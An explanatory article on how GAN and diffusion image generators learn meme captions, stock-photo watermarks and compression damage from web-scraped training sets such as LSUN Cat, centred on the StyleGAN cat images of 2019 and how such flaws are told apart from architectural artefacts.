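# How image generators learn meme text, watermarks and other unintended content from their training images

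## How an image generator learns from a collection of pictures

An image generator is a computer program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Most of these collections come from the web, and web pictures can also contain meme text, logos that stock-photo agencies print across their samples, signatures, borders, and blocky damage from heavy file compression. Generators reproduce these things along with the cats, faces and bedrooms that their makers wanted. In the best-known case, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, two generators from the chip company NVIDIA, produced cat pictures, some of them with blocky, illegible lettering. Incidental content is a convenient name for anything in the training images that the people who chose them did not want the model to learn.

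Much of machine learning consists of labelling things, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts this with generative modelling, which starts with a large unlabelled dataset. The program fits a model that captures the characteristics of the data, then generates synthetic examples that resemble it. Nobody separately defines what a good picture of a cat would be. The only standard is resemblance to the data, so the model has to match whatever the collection contains.

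### The training loop of a GAN

Both NVIDIA generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. One network, the generator, makes images. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the training collection or from the generator. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of both networks in a fixed cycle. The sizes below come from the face generator in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which presented Progressive GAN.

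1. The program draws a list of random numbers, 512 of them in Progressive GAN. They have no meaning in advance.
2. The generator turns the list into an image. Its first layers produce a grid of 4 × 4 points, and later layers double the resolution again and again until the picture has its full size.
3. The discriminator takes in a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and outputs a single number for each. In the 2014 design this number is the probability that the image is real. Progressive GAN mostly uses a later variant, in which it is a score without fixed limits.
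4. The training algorithm adjusts the discriminator's weights so that real images score higher and generated ones lower.
5. The program draws fresh random numbers, the generator makes new images from them, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator scores those images higher.

The cycle then repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator updates for each generator update, but used one of each in their experiments, as Progressive GAN does. Progressive GAN starts with images of 4 × 4 pixels. It shows the discriminator 800,000 real pictures at that size before adding the layers for the next resolution, and each later stage uses hundreds of thousands more.

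In step 5, the algorithm works backwards from the discriminator's score. It calculates how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then uses this to calculate how the score would change if each weight in the generator changed slightly. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a technical survey of the field, points out that the generator therefore gets no update directly from a training image. It learns about fur or lettering only through the discriminator's scores. If a feature of the real pictures doesn't affect those scores, the generator is not trained to reproduce it.

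Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition driving both to improve until the fakes pass for genuine. The analogy is weaker for unwanted content, because the discriminator learns only from examples, whereas a police officer has some independent idea of what a banknote should look like and would not accept a coffee stain as part of the design just because many notes have one.

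In theory, the contest ends when the generator's images occur with the same frequencies as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than guess. In practice, the two networks have to improve together. The generator can start to produce the same image from many different lists of random numbers if it gets too many updates while the discriminator gets none. After training, the developers discard the discriminator and keep the generator, which turns any list of 512 random numbers into a picture.

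### Generators without labels or prompts

None of the five steps is specific to cats. This kind of generator is called unconditional because its only input is random numbers, with no label or text prompt. In the Progressive GAN experiments, the NVIDIA team trained a separate network on each of the 30 categories of LSUN, a large collection of web images, using identical settings each time. The network that produces cats and the one that produces bedrooms began as the same program and differ because they were trained on different images.

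Somebody used the word "cat" to choose the pictures, but the training loop works only on their pixels, with no list of wanted and unwanted features. Whiskers and bands of white capital letters are both patterns that appear in many of the pictures.

An unconditional model can still learn a good deal of structure from regularities in its training pictures. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the StyleGAN paper, Karras, Laine and Aila report that their face generator learned to control pose and identity separately from details such as freckles and the placement of hairs, although nobody had labelled any of these.

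The alternative is a conditional model. Mirza and Osindero's *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), according to Shirvani, extended the original design by giving both the generator and the discriminator a class label, so that a user can ask for a particular kind of picture. The Progressive GAN paper finds that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best generators with labels scored clearly above the best without them. It attributes most of the gap to "ghosts", in-between images that an unlabelled generator inevitably produces as it passes from one class to another. But a label applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the cat and which to a caption underneath.

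### The training distribution and its sources

Researchers use the term "training distribution" for the probabilities with which different kinds of image occur in the data a generator learns from. Suppose that a tenth of the pictures in a cat collection have lettering along the top edge and a fiftieth show cats in hats. A generator that matched this distribution exactly would put lettering on one picture in ten and a hat on one in fifty. The training distribution can differ a lot from the distribution of cats in the world, where writing rarely appears above a cat.

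How people assemble the collection therefore matters a great deal, and LSUN is a well-documented example. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) gathered candidate images for *LSUN* through Google Images. They combined each category name with common adjectives and repeated the queries for every three-day period since 2009 to get round the limit on search results. For "dog" alone this produced more than 111 million distinct URLs. Across all categories they downloaded over a billion images and kept the roughly 60% whose shorter side measured more than 256 pixels.

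The people who assembled the collection left duplicates in. Copies of one picture usually differed in compression, size or cropping, and removing them from tens of millions of files would have taken a lot of work. A widely circulated picture could enter the collection many times, and each copy increased its share of the training data.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then labelled a sample of images from each category by answering a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a kitchen?". Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers and used it to score the remaining images. They added high-scoring images to the dataset, discarded low-scoring ones, and put the uncertain ones through another round. On average, the procedure sorted 40 images for every one that a person labelled, so no person checked the great majority of them.

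The workers were told to reject an image if solid lettering covered the object of interest, and also to reject collages and cartoons. These rules allowed a caption above or below a cat, as long as the animal was in plain view. This was a sensible standard because Yu and colleagues wanted data for training classifiers, and a caption doesn't change whether a picture shows a cat. When experts later checked 2,000 images from 11 of the object categories, they found about 90% of the labels correct. The main mistakes were toys, computer-rendered images, collages and edited photographs, so some images that the rules excluded had still got through.

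The other common method is a crawl, in which a program works through a website and downloads what it finds. Karras and colleagues crawled the photo-sharing site Flickr for the 70,000 portraits in their face dataset, and remark that the dataset inherits all of Flickr's biases. They cleaned it more thoroughly than LSUN was cleaned, using automatic filters and Mechanical Turk workers, who removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo.

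People add text to web pictures to make jokes, agencies print their names across photographs to discourage copying, and shops put borders around their product shots. By the time a search engine or a crawler finds the file, these additions are ordinary pixels. A JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, has no separate layer for lettering that a dataset builder could switch off. Training pictures can also contain compression damage, since a picture loses detail and gains blocky edges every time someone saves it at low quality. Karras and colleagues write that in many of StyleGAN's bedroom images, the most objectionable flaw was severe compression damage inherited from the training pictures.

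### Scoring a generator

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They run the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and use the numbers from one of its last layers to summarize the features in each picture. They then compute the mean m and the covariance C (how the features vary together) for the generated set, and m_w and C_w for the real set. The distance d between the two sets is given by d² = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½), where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better, but the real images used in the comparison normally still have their captions and logos, so a low FID does not show that the generated images are free of them.

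### From GANs to diffusion models

GANs led image generation when the cat pictures appeared. The two NVIDIA papers circulated in 2017 and 2018, and each came out at a conference a year later. According to the first, models that predict an image pixel by pixel gave sharp results but ran slowly, while variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, were easy to train but tended to produce blurry images. GANs produced sharp images, but at fairly low resolution and with limited variety, and Progressive GAN was meant to improve both. Shirvani also dates the sharp rise in image quality to the series of papers that began around 2018.

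Diffusion models have since replaced earlier methods for many uses. During training, the program adds random noise to an image in small steps until almost only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The training data pairs each image with a written description, often taken from the web page where the image appeared. (Researchers often call these descriptions "captions", a word that can also mean the lettering inside a meme.) The network receives the description with the noisy image and learns to use it in removing the noise. Later, a user's prompt takes the description's place. Most prompts don't mention logos or borders, but the network has learned to restore training images with everything printed on them.

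Shirvani's March 2026 survey calls diffusion "a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems" and treats flow matching as the more recent development. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and moves from noise to image along a learned path in fewer steps. Current text-to-image generators such as *Z-Image* (2025) combine diffusion with the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, are also still used.

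GANs are still used, mainly because they need only one pass through the network per image. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) compares the families of generators on a benchmark in which the model receives a class label from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and produces a 256 × 256 pixel picture. Its GAN reaches an FID of 2.18 in a single pass. The best diffusion model in the comparison reaches 1.35 but takes 250 steps with two passes each. An earlier, widely used diffusion transformer scores 2.27 with the same number of steps, so the gap in quality on this small task is modest. The families differ more in how they scale. Diffusion and autoregressive models improve reliably as developers add computing power and data, whereas Hyun and colleagues found that enlarging a GAN without changing its settings often made training break down.

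## The cat images of 2018 and 2019

NVIDIA researchers posted *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* in October 2017 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The main results shown in the paper were large, detailed faces. The cats are in an appendix, which shows 256 × 256 pixel samples from all 30 LSUN categories. The researchers used every available picture of bedrooms and dogs, but only 100,000 for each of the other categories, including cats. They considered this very limited for most categories, so they also trained on mirror images of the pictures.

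In May 2018 Adrian Colyer, who reviewed computer science papers on his blog *The Morning Paper*, cropped one of the generated cats to show where such methods still struggled. The picture resembled an internet meme, with lettering that was roughly in the right place but unrecognizable as writing. Colyer thought the cat itself looked pretty good. A reader blamed the unrecognizable letters on the mirrored training pictures.

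The NVIDIA team didn't mention lettering in its brief notes on the LSUN samples, but it had noticed a related effect in faces. For one comparison, the team used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because its pictures contain compression damage, blur and jagged edges that are hard for a generator to reproduce. Some of the generated faces were also blurred or jagged. The researchers explain that "this is a flaw of the dataset, which the model learns to replicate faithfully".

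### StyleGAN's cats

StyleGAN followed in December 2018 with a redesigned generator. Hugging Face's *Model Zoo*, a list of downloadable networks, gives 1,657,266 training pictures for the cat network, more than 16 times as many as Progressive GAN had. Karras and colleagues trained it at 256 × 256 pixels until the discriminator had processed 70 million real images, so each picture came up about 42 times on average. This time they did not use mirror images.

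The cat network reached an FID of 8.53, against 2.65 for a bedroom network trained for just as long at the same image size. Karras and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wide variation in the cats' poses, the camera's distance, and the backgrounds. StyleGAN adds fresh random noise at every layer so that the generator can vary small details, such as the placement of single hairs, without changing the rest of the picture. In the cat network, they found that this noise also changed the position of the paws, a sign that the network had trouble with anatomy.

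Janelle Shane, a researcher who trains neural networks and writes about their odder results on her blog, AI Weirdness, brought the lettering to wider attention. On 7 February 2019 she reported that some of StyleGAN's cat images contained meme text in white, blocky letters. Others had what looked like the watermark of Shutterstock, a stock-photo agency, with the name misspelled. Many of the cats also resembled Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity. Shane found that pictures of several kittens tended to contain one normal kitten and several malformed ones, and that the people who occasionally appeared beside the cats looked worse than the cats.

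PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI is generating totally believable human faces, completely cursed cats* also mentions a few images with meme lettering, and guesses that a library of cat pictures from the internet was bound to contain some memes. The NVIDIA researchers declined to be interviewed for Live Science's *AI Sucks at Making Adorable Cat Photos, Clearly Misses the Entire Point*, so the article relies on Shane for its explanation of the cats.

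The two cat networks are not entirely independent, because StyleGAN grew out of Progressive GAN's code and kept the same discriminator design. But they differed in their generators, the amount of data and the use of mirror images, and both produced lettering. Each network's only inputs were LSUN pictures and random numbers. The lettering must have come from the pictures, because although a design fault could produce smudges or repeated patterns, it's hard to see how it could produce rows of white capitals where a meme has its caption, or something close to the name of a particular photo agency.

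### How captioned cats passed the check

Both cat networks trained on LSUN Cat, a dataset of pictures from Google Images searches, although StyleGAN's faces came from Flickr. Shane correctly inferred from the memes that the cat pictures came from the web. The way Mechanical Turk workers and a classifier sorted the search results shows how a meme could get into the dataset.

Yu and colleagues gave each worker batches of 205 pictures. Of these, 150 needed labels and the other 55 had known answers, 15 of them for practice and 40 for catching careless work. Each picture filled the window, with a question about whether it belonged to the category. The answer was "No" unless the worker pressed the space bar. Two workers labelled every picture, and the team kept only the labels they agreed on. Workers normally finished a batch within five minutes, or about a second and a half per picture.

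These are sensible precautions against one kind of mistake, a picture in the cat folder that doesn't show a cat. Workers even had to reject an object that appeared only on a magazine page or television screen in the photograph, because the object itself wasn't physically present. But the rules excluded only solid text that covered the object of interest, so a worker who followed them would accept most memes. The rules also allowed stock-photo watermarks, which often run across the animal but are translucent, so the cat remains easy to see.

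The classifier extended these decisions to the pictures that nobody had labelled. In each round, the program found the score above which 95% of the pictures in a labelled test sample belonged to the category, and accepted every unlabelled picture that scored higher. The classifier was trained on the decisions of workers who accepted captioned cats, so its training would not have taught it to score such pictures low. In the early rounds, it evaluated only the central part of each picture, which would have cut off some of the lettering at the edges. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this effect, and it may have been small.

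Their estimate that about 90% of the labels were correct therefore gives no information about captions, because every label in LSUN Cat could have been correct with all the memes still in it.

According to their notes on the data files, Yu and colleagues shrank each image until its shorter side was 256 pixels, then saved it as a JPEG at quality 75, on a scale that normally runs to 100, before releasing it. If the original's shorter side was 1,024 pixels, letters 40 pixels tall shrank to 10. Saving the pictures as JPEGs also compressed them again, whatever their condition when they came off the web.

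### Grumpy Cat

Grumpy Cat was an American pet with a downturned mouth whose photographs spread as memes from 2012 onwards. AI Weirdness says she was only one cat but had a profound effect on what the network learned about cats in general. This fits how an unconditional model learns, because it is trained to reproduce each look as often as it appears in the training pictures, however few animals those pictures show.

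The way LSUN was built gives some reasons to expect a high share of Grumpy Cat images. The searches went back to 2009, so they covered the height of her fame, and the duplicates left in the collection would have favoured an animal whose pictures were widely shared. The adjectives in the search terms may also have contributed, since a search for "grumpy cat" would have returned mostly pictures of her. The paper doesn't list the adjectives used for animals, so this is only a guess.

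Shane's observation is informal, since she judged by resemblance and gave no count. Many cats have pale fur and a dark face, and a network that draws mouths badly will make some of them droop, so a generated cat could look like Grumpy Cat by chance. A firmer test would count the photographs of Grumpy Cat in LSUN and compare the generated cats with them.

### The copycat websites

Most people who saw StyleGAN's pictures saw them on websites. NVIDIA had released the code by early February 2019. On 11 February Phillip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, put up This Person Does Not Exist, a page that showed a new artificial face each time a visitor refreshed it. It had more than 4 million visits in about a week. Wang added This Cat Does Not Exist soon afterwards, and Synced (2019) describes several imitations. Nathan Glover, an Australian developer, made These Cats Do Not Exist. Christopher Schmidt,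 an engineer at Google, generated rental listings with rooms and hosts, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen generated anime faces.

The cat site had the same unwanted content that Shane had described. In *A New AI Draws Cats, and They're Utterly Grotesque*, Tangermann complains of meme text and distorted human faces, presumably the cats' owners. Wang may have used the cat network that NVIDIA had released, in which case he, Shane and Tangermann were all looking at the same network's output. If he gathered his own cat pictures instead, his site would be a third case, with lettering that came from a different collection.

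Paez supports the first version in his Inverse article *'This Person Does Not Exist' Has Spawned a Host of A.I.-Powered Copycats*. He writes that Wang trained the algorithm on "completely random cat pictures", including memes and both indoor and outdoor shots. Paez had spoken to Wang, which gives the claim some weight. But he quotes Wang as saying only that the generator "isn't really good" and that a bigger network and better training data would improve it. Wang could have said the same about a network he had downloaded.

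The other evidence points to the released network:

- NVIDIA's release notes, in a copy held by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, list ready-trained networks as well as a folder of generated cats, and *Model Zoo* lists the cat network among the official ones.
- Business Insider's *The AI tech behind scary-real celebrity 'deepfakes' is being used to create...* explains both cat sites by the ready-trained cat model in NVIDIA's code.
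- Wang had already done the same thing with faces. According to PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019), he wrote that he had decided to put up "that specific pretrained model" because people respond so strongly to faces.
- The cat site was online by 19 February, eight days after the face site. Karras and colleagues put their own training time at about a week on a machine with eight high-end processors, which is a lot of computing for a site that Wang says he made for free because some people on Reddit had asked for it.

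The evidence for Glover's site is more direct, because the code notes indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *Generating Cat images using StyleGAN* name NVIDIA's released cat model file. Glover created the repository on 21 February, and Synced had written about his site by 27 February.

Wang almost certainly used the released model too, although none of these articles quotes him saying so. Paez's description of random pictures that include memes fits LSUN Cat very well. He may have mistaken a description of NVIDIA's training data for a description of data Wang had collected. Tangermann's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of cat images is too low for this network, which trained on about 1.7 million. The websites made the lettering famous, but they don't add a third case to the two from NVIDIA.

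### How common the lettering was

Neither Yu and colleagues nor the two NVIDIA papers report how many cats in the training data had captions or watermarks. The people who wrote about the generated cats didn't count how many had lettering either. Colyer showed a single picture, PC Gamer mentioned "a few", and Shane collected her favourites, which can't be used to estimate a rate. These sources therefore don't show whether the networks added lettering more often, less often or about as often as it appeared in the training pictures.

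LSUN is public, as are 100,000 of StyleGAN's cats, which Shane links to in her post, so estimating how often lettering appears in each set would not take much work. Someone could draw 1,000 pictures at random from each and count those with lettering. If 5% of a sample had it, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference between the two sets.

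The person doing the count would have to watch out for truncation, a setting Karras and colleagues used for the cats printed in their paper. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into a second list of 512 numbers, w, which controls the picture's appearance. Truncation replaces w with w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where w̄ is the average list and ψ is a number below 1. With ψ = 0.7, each list moves 30% of the way towards the average. This generally improves the pictures by avoiding unusual combinations, which came up rarely in training, but it also makes them less varied.

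Karras and colleagues applied truncation only in the layers from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32, which determine the broad layout of an image. A band of text across the top is part of the layout, so truncation could change how often captions appear, probably making them rarer if most training pictures have none. The paper's sheet of cats is uncurated, meaning nobody picked out the best ones, but because of truncation it would still be a poor basis for counting how often lettering appears. A count should use images without truncation, as the FID of 8.53 does.

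### Why the faces came out better

StyleGAN's cats looked much worse than its faces. The network that generated cats occasionally generated people too, and did it badly, although a network of the same design had produced excellent portraits. In AI Weirdness, Shane takes this as proof that the difference "was all in the training data".

The argument counts against one alternative explanation, that the design suits human beings and fails on animals, because the people in the cat pictures should then have looked fine. But "training data" covers several things. LSUN Cat contains unwanted memes and watermarks, but it also contains cats asleep, upside down or half out of the frame, which a good cat generator should be able to draw. The people in it are presumably owners holding their pets, often with only an arm or part of a face in view. The network may have drawn people badly because it had few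 good examples of them, a problem unrelated to captions.

Shane gave Live Science a fuller account soon afterwards. She called the cat data noisy because it included things other than cats, but she also pointed to the variety of poses and distances. The portraits lacked this variety in position because Karras and colleagues had automatically aligned and cropped them. A generator trained on aligned faces can learn to put an eye in much the same place each time, whereas a cat's eye can be anywhere in the picture, closed, or hidden behind a paw.

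The results for StyleGAN's other subjects help to narrow this down. The figures come from Karras and colleagues and from *Model Zoo*.

| Subject | Training pictures | Images processed in training | Picture size | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from Flickr | 70,000 | 25 million | 1024 × 1024 | 4.40 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 3,033,042 | 70 million | 256 × 256 | 2.65 |
| LSUN cars | 5,520,756 | 46 million | 512 × 384 | 3.27 |
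| LSUN cats | 1,657,266 | 70 million | 256 × 256 | 8.53 |

The cat network had more than 20 times as many pictures as the face network, so a shortage of pictures was clearly not the problem. The pictures' web origin doesn't explain it either, because the bedroom pictures came through the same searches and labelling process, and many were badly compressed, yet the bedroom network has the best score in the table. Fewer people probably make memes out of bedrooms, but the comparison still favours Karras and colleagues' explanation that cats vary more in pose and distance.

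FID scores for different subjects are only roughly comparable, because each one measures the distance to a different set of real pictures. Bedrooms score better than faces in the table, but a viewer wouldn't necessarily find the bedrooms more convincing.

Two other face networks in Hugging Face's list, both at 256 × 256 pixels, allow a rough test of alignment. The one trained on the aligned Flickr faces has an FID of 5.70. The one trained on CelebA faces that are not fully aligned to the centre has an FID of 7.03, much closer to the cats' score, even though it had more pictures and twice as much training. The networks used different photographs, so alignment may not be the only cause of the gap.

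A later experiment by Shane suggests the same thing. In a post on AI Weirdness (2020), she took 3,934 frames from a video of a single tortoiseshell cat and trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on them for about five hours. Of four results she showed, two looked nearly right, one had two pupils in one eye, and one had a long, doglike nose. The network did best at showing the cat looking off to the right, its pose for most of the video. The collection was tiny compared with LSUN, but every frame showed the same cat.

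The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pose, though. The video also had no memes or stock photographs, the network was a newer version, and Shane started from a copy already trained on human faces. The NVIDIA results have a similar weakness, because the team compared versions of StyleGAN on two collections of faces and then reused the chosen setup for cats. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a design chosen for faces, which would make Shane's "all" too strong. To separate the causes, someone would have to train one network on LSUN Cat without the captioned pictures and another on cats cropped and aligned as carefully as the faces were.

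## What counts as incidental content

Content is incidental if it appears in the training images and the people who chose those images did not want the model to learn it. Anyone can look through the images for captions, but image files do not record what those people wanted the model to learn.

Suppose two developers train image generators on LSUN Cat, one to make pictures of cats and the other to make memes. If they use the same code, settings and starting random numbers, they will get equivalent networks. Lettering in the generated images is a flaw to the first developer but is what the second wanted. A program that examined only the pictures, or only the finished network, could not determine which developer had trained the network.

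Developers also rarely write down what they don't want. The StyleGAN team called the compression damage in its bedroom images objectionable, but neither NVIDIA paper says whether captions in cat images were unwanted. It's safe to assume that researchers demonstrating a cat generator didn't want misspelled watermarks, but that assumption is weaker for things like collars.

The same people can want a feature for one purpose and reject it for another. In its CelebA comparison, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* used the photographs' blur and jagged edges to test how faithfully a generator copies. The researchers measured the distance between small patches from 16,384 real and 16,384 generated images at several levels of detail. The finest level captures edge sharpness and noise, so a generator that produced cleaner faces than the training photographs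 would have scored worse. The average distance fell from 9.28 for the method they started with to 2.96 for their full method with a larger network and longer training. For their high-resolution portraits, the same researchers prepared a cleaned version of the collection, CelebA-HQ.

Developers can also introduce jagged edges while preparing a dataset. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank StyleGAN's face photographs from 1024 to 256 pixels with several common software libraries, some of which leave jagged edges because they skip a smoothing step. They then trained StyleGAN2 on each version. The networks trained on jagged pictures got better (lower) FID scores, between 4.8 and 5.1, compared with 6.2 for the network trained on properly smoothed pictures. Parmar and colleagues suggest that the smoothed pictures are harder to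 model because they keep more of the original information. They add that the jagged versions probably differ from "the natural visual data we wish to model", so the better scores don't show that those networks model natural images better.

### Removing a feature and training again

In principle, an experiment can show whether a feature of the output comes from the training images. A developer removes the feature from every training image, trains a new model with the same design and settings, and checks whether the feature disappears from the output. If 5% of the original model's cat images have lettering and almost none of the new model's do, the lettering came from the training images. If the rate stays at 5%, something else produces it. A rate in between would suggest more than one cause.

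Removing meme captions from training images is hard. Someone has to find every caption, then either paint over it, which leaves marks of its own, or delete the picture, which also removes its other content, such as a cat. For blur and compression, it's easier to run the experiment in reverse, starting with clean pictures and damaging them.

Kaneko and Harada (2020), in *Blur, Noise, and Compression Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs on degraded versions of the small images in CIFAR-10. An ordinary GAN trained on clean pictures had an FID of 18.5 (lower is better). The FID rose to 21.0 when they saved a quarter of the pictures as JPEGs, at quality settings between 60 and 100, then to 24.7 with half of them compressed, 29.0 with three quarters and 33.3 with all of them. The samples in the paper show the same kinds of damage as the training pictures, and the steady rise would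 fit a network that copies the damage in proportion, though a worse FID could have many causes. Blurring all the pictures had a larger effect, with an FID of 47.9 for out-of-focus blur and 36.1 for motion blur.

### Flaws that come from the network

Some flaws, called architectural artefacts, come from the design of the network or the way developers train it. Cleaning the training images does not remove them, because they were never in the images.

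Checkerboard patterns are the clearest example of an artifact that comes from a model's design rather than its training images. Many early generators enlarged images with an operation called deconvolution, in which each point of a small grid paints a square on a larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap unevenly. Some pixels along a line then receive twice as many contributions as others, and in two dimensions the difference can be fourfold. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found the pattern in the output of generators with random weights, before any training, so the generators cannot have learned it from images. When they replaced deconvolution with plain resizing followed by an ordinary layer, the checkerboards disappeared both before and after training. The design of the discriminator can also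 cause checkerboards, because it can pass much stronger corrections to some pixels than to their neighbours.

Most StyleGAN images contained a blob that looked like a drop of water, and even where no blob was visible, one appeared in the grids of numbers inside the network. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, traces the blobs to a step that rescales each grid separately and so discards information about their relative strengths. Karras, Laine and colleagues suspect that the generator makes up for this by producing a very strong spike in one small area, which dominates the rescaling calculation and so determines the strength of everything else in the grid. When they removed the rescaling step, the droplets disappeared completely, even though the training photographs were the same. With a gentler substitute for that step, the FID for faces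 changed only from 4.40 to 4.39. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes the blobs to growing signal strengths that StyleGAN's architecture encourages.

If that explanation is right, the droplets are a product of training, like the captions on the cats. But a droplet is a workaround that helps the network function, and it can appear even if no training photograph contains one. Knowing that a network learned a feature is therefore not enough to tell whether the feature came from the training images.

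Other architectural artefacts are invisible. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Ning Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) trained ten copies of Progressive GAN on the same pictures, changing only the seed, which sets the random numbers a network starts from. They trained a classifier to decide which of the ten networks had made an image, or whether it was a real photograph. The classifier was right 99.14% of the time for faces and 97.04% for bedrooms, where guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. All ten networks had the same training pictures, so the pictures can't explain the differences between them. When two networks also shared a seed, the classifier did no better than chance.

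In the same study, Yu, Davis and Fritz trained networks on sets of 100,000 pictures that overlapped to varying degrees. The classifier could tell the networks apart even when their training sets differed by a single picture, so any edit to a dataset will change the fine detail of the output. The retraining experiment therefore has to show that a feature disappears across many generated images, preferably from several training runs with different seeds.

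Finding the part of a network that produces a flaw does not show where the flaw came from. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined 512 units in one layer of a Progressive GAN and identified the 20 that were most active in images with visible defects. Switching these off improved the FID from 52.87 to 32.11, while switching off 20 random units lowered it only to 52.27. But the repair would have worked equally well whether the defects came from bad training photographs or from bad network design.

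### The damaged bedrooms

Karras and colleagues suspected that StyleGAN's results were approaching the limits of the data, but they did not retrain the model to check that its bedrooms had inherited their compression damage. Nobody can run that experiment exactly, because the LSUN team released the pictures only as JPEGs. Kaneko and Harada left LSUN Bedroom out of their study because there were no undamaged versions to compare with.

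The nearest substitute is a comparison by Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. To measure it, Corvi and colleagues run each image through a filter that removes noise, keep only the removed noise, and calculate how strongly it repeats at different distances, averaged over 1,000 images. They tested two diffusion models, ADM and Latent Diffusion, each in a version trained on LSUN Bedroom and a version trained on ImageNet. The grid was clear in the LSUN bedrooms and in the bedrooms that both models generated. It was barely visible in ImageNet and absent from the images generated by the ImageNet versions.

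This is an imperfect test because ImageNet and LSUN differ in much more than compression, but the subject of bedrooms can hardly explain a grid with 8-pixel spacing. Network design is a more plausible alternative explanation. Latent Diffusion works on a shrunken version of the image and enlarges it at the end. Corvi and colleagues found that this enlarging also leaves a regular pattern, with a spacing of four pixels in models that enlarge by a factor of four and eight pixels in one that enlarges by eight. An 8-pixel grid could therefore come from either compression or enlarging. The ADM results are stronger evidence for compression because ADM works on full-size images, with no enlarging step, and its bedrooms had the grid too. The pattern also matches real photographs saved at quality 75, the setting the LSUN team used.

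That setting probably doesn't account for the damage reported in the StyleGAN paper. According to Parmar and colleagues, a photograph saved at quality 75 is hard to distinguish by eye from the original, whereas the damage in the bedroom images was severe. Most of the visible damage must have been in the files before LSUN collected them. The grid shows that generators can learn compression traces from this dataset, so they very plausibly learned the worse damage from it too, though this isn't proven.

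A generator can also learn only some of the compression traces in its training images. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on LSUN's church pictures, also saved at quality 75, and got an FID of 4.00. When they compressed the generated churches too, the FID improved to 3.48 at quality 87, the best setting. The improvement shows that StyleGAN2 had not fully reproduced the compression. It seems to have learned part of it, since a network that had learned none would presumably have done best at quality 75.

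### Related problems with other names

A wrong label is a mistake about what a picture shows, such as a dog in the cat folder. Correcting labels does not remove captions from the images. Kaneko and Harada similarly separate research on damaged labels from research on damaged images. The two problems overlap in an unconditional model, because the folder is the only label. For example, a toy cat that LSUN's checks missed is both a labelling mistake and something nobody wanted the generator to learn.

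In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training examples to make the model misbehave. A stock-photo agency also prints its watermark deliberately, but not to affect a generator. The retraining experiment can't distinguish the two cases, because the feature would disappear in both. It also can't identify features that the developers want, such as an invisible fingerprint that researchers plant in training images so that the generator will reproduce it.

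In machine learning, "data contamination" usually refers to test-set leakage rather than to captions and watermarks. Leakage occurs when examples meant for testing a model get into its training data, so the model scores better than it should. The leaked examples may have nothing wrong with them. The idea of leakage also doesn't fit the cat generators well, because Karras and colleagues followed normal practice and calculated FID by comparing generated images with 50,000 pictures from the training set.

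Training on the output of other models is a different kind of category because it describes where the pictures came from, but those pictures can still contain incidental content. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) tests classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, that were all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Such pictures were expected to carry no traces of camera files or past processing. The classifiers still picked up traces of JPEG compression and resizing, about as much as classifiers trained on real photographs did, which suggests that Stable Diffusion had reproduced these traces from its own training data. Architectural artefacts could pass from one model to another in the same way. If a developer trained a new generator on StyleGAN's faces, the droplets would be incidental content in its training images.

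### Hands, collars and captions

An owner's hand on a cat would easily pass the retraining experiment, since a generator that had never seen a hand would be unlikely to draw one. But whether the hand is unwanted depends on how the image will be used. A company that makes pet advertisements might be glad of it, while someone illustrating a guide to cat breeds would want it gone.

Whether something was in front of the camera is a good guide to whether most developers want a model to learn it, but it doesn't work as a definition of incidental content. Hands and collars were in front of the camera, while captions, watermarks and compression came later. However, motion blur arises during the exposure, and a stranger may walk through the background, and both are usually unwelcome. In a model meant to make memes, the caption is part of the product, so the unreadable letters would be a failure to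 learn something wanted.

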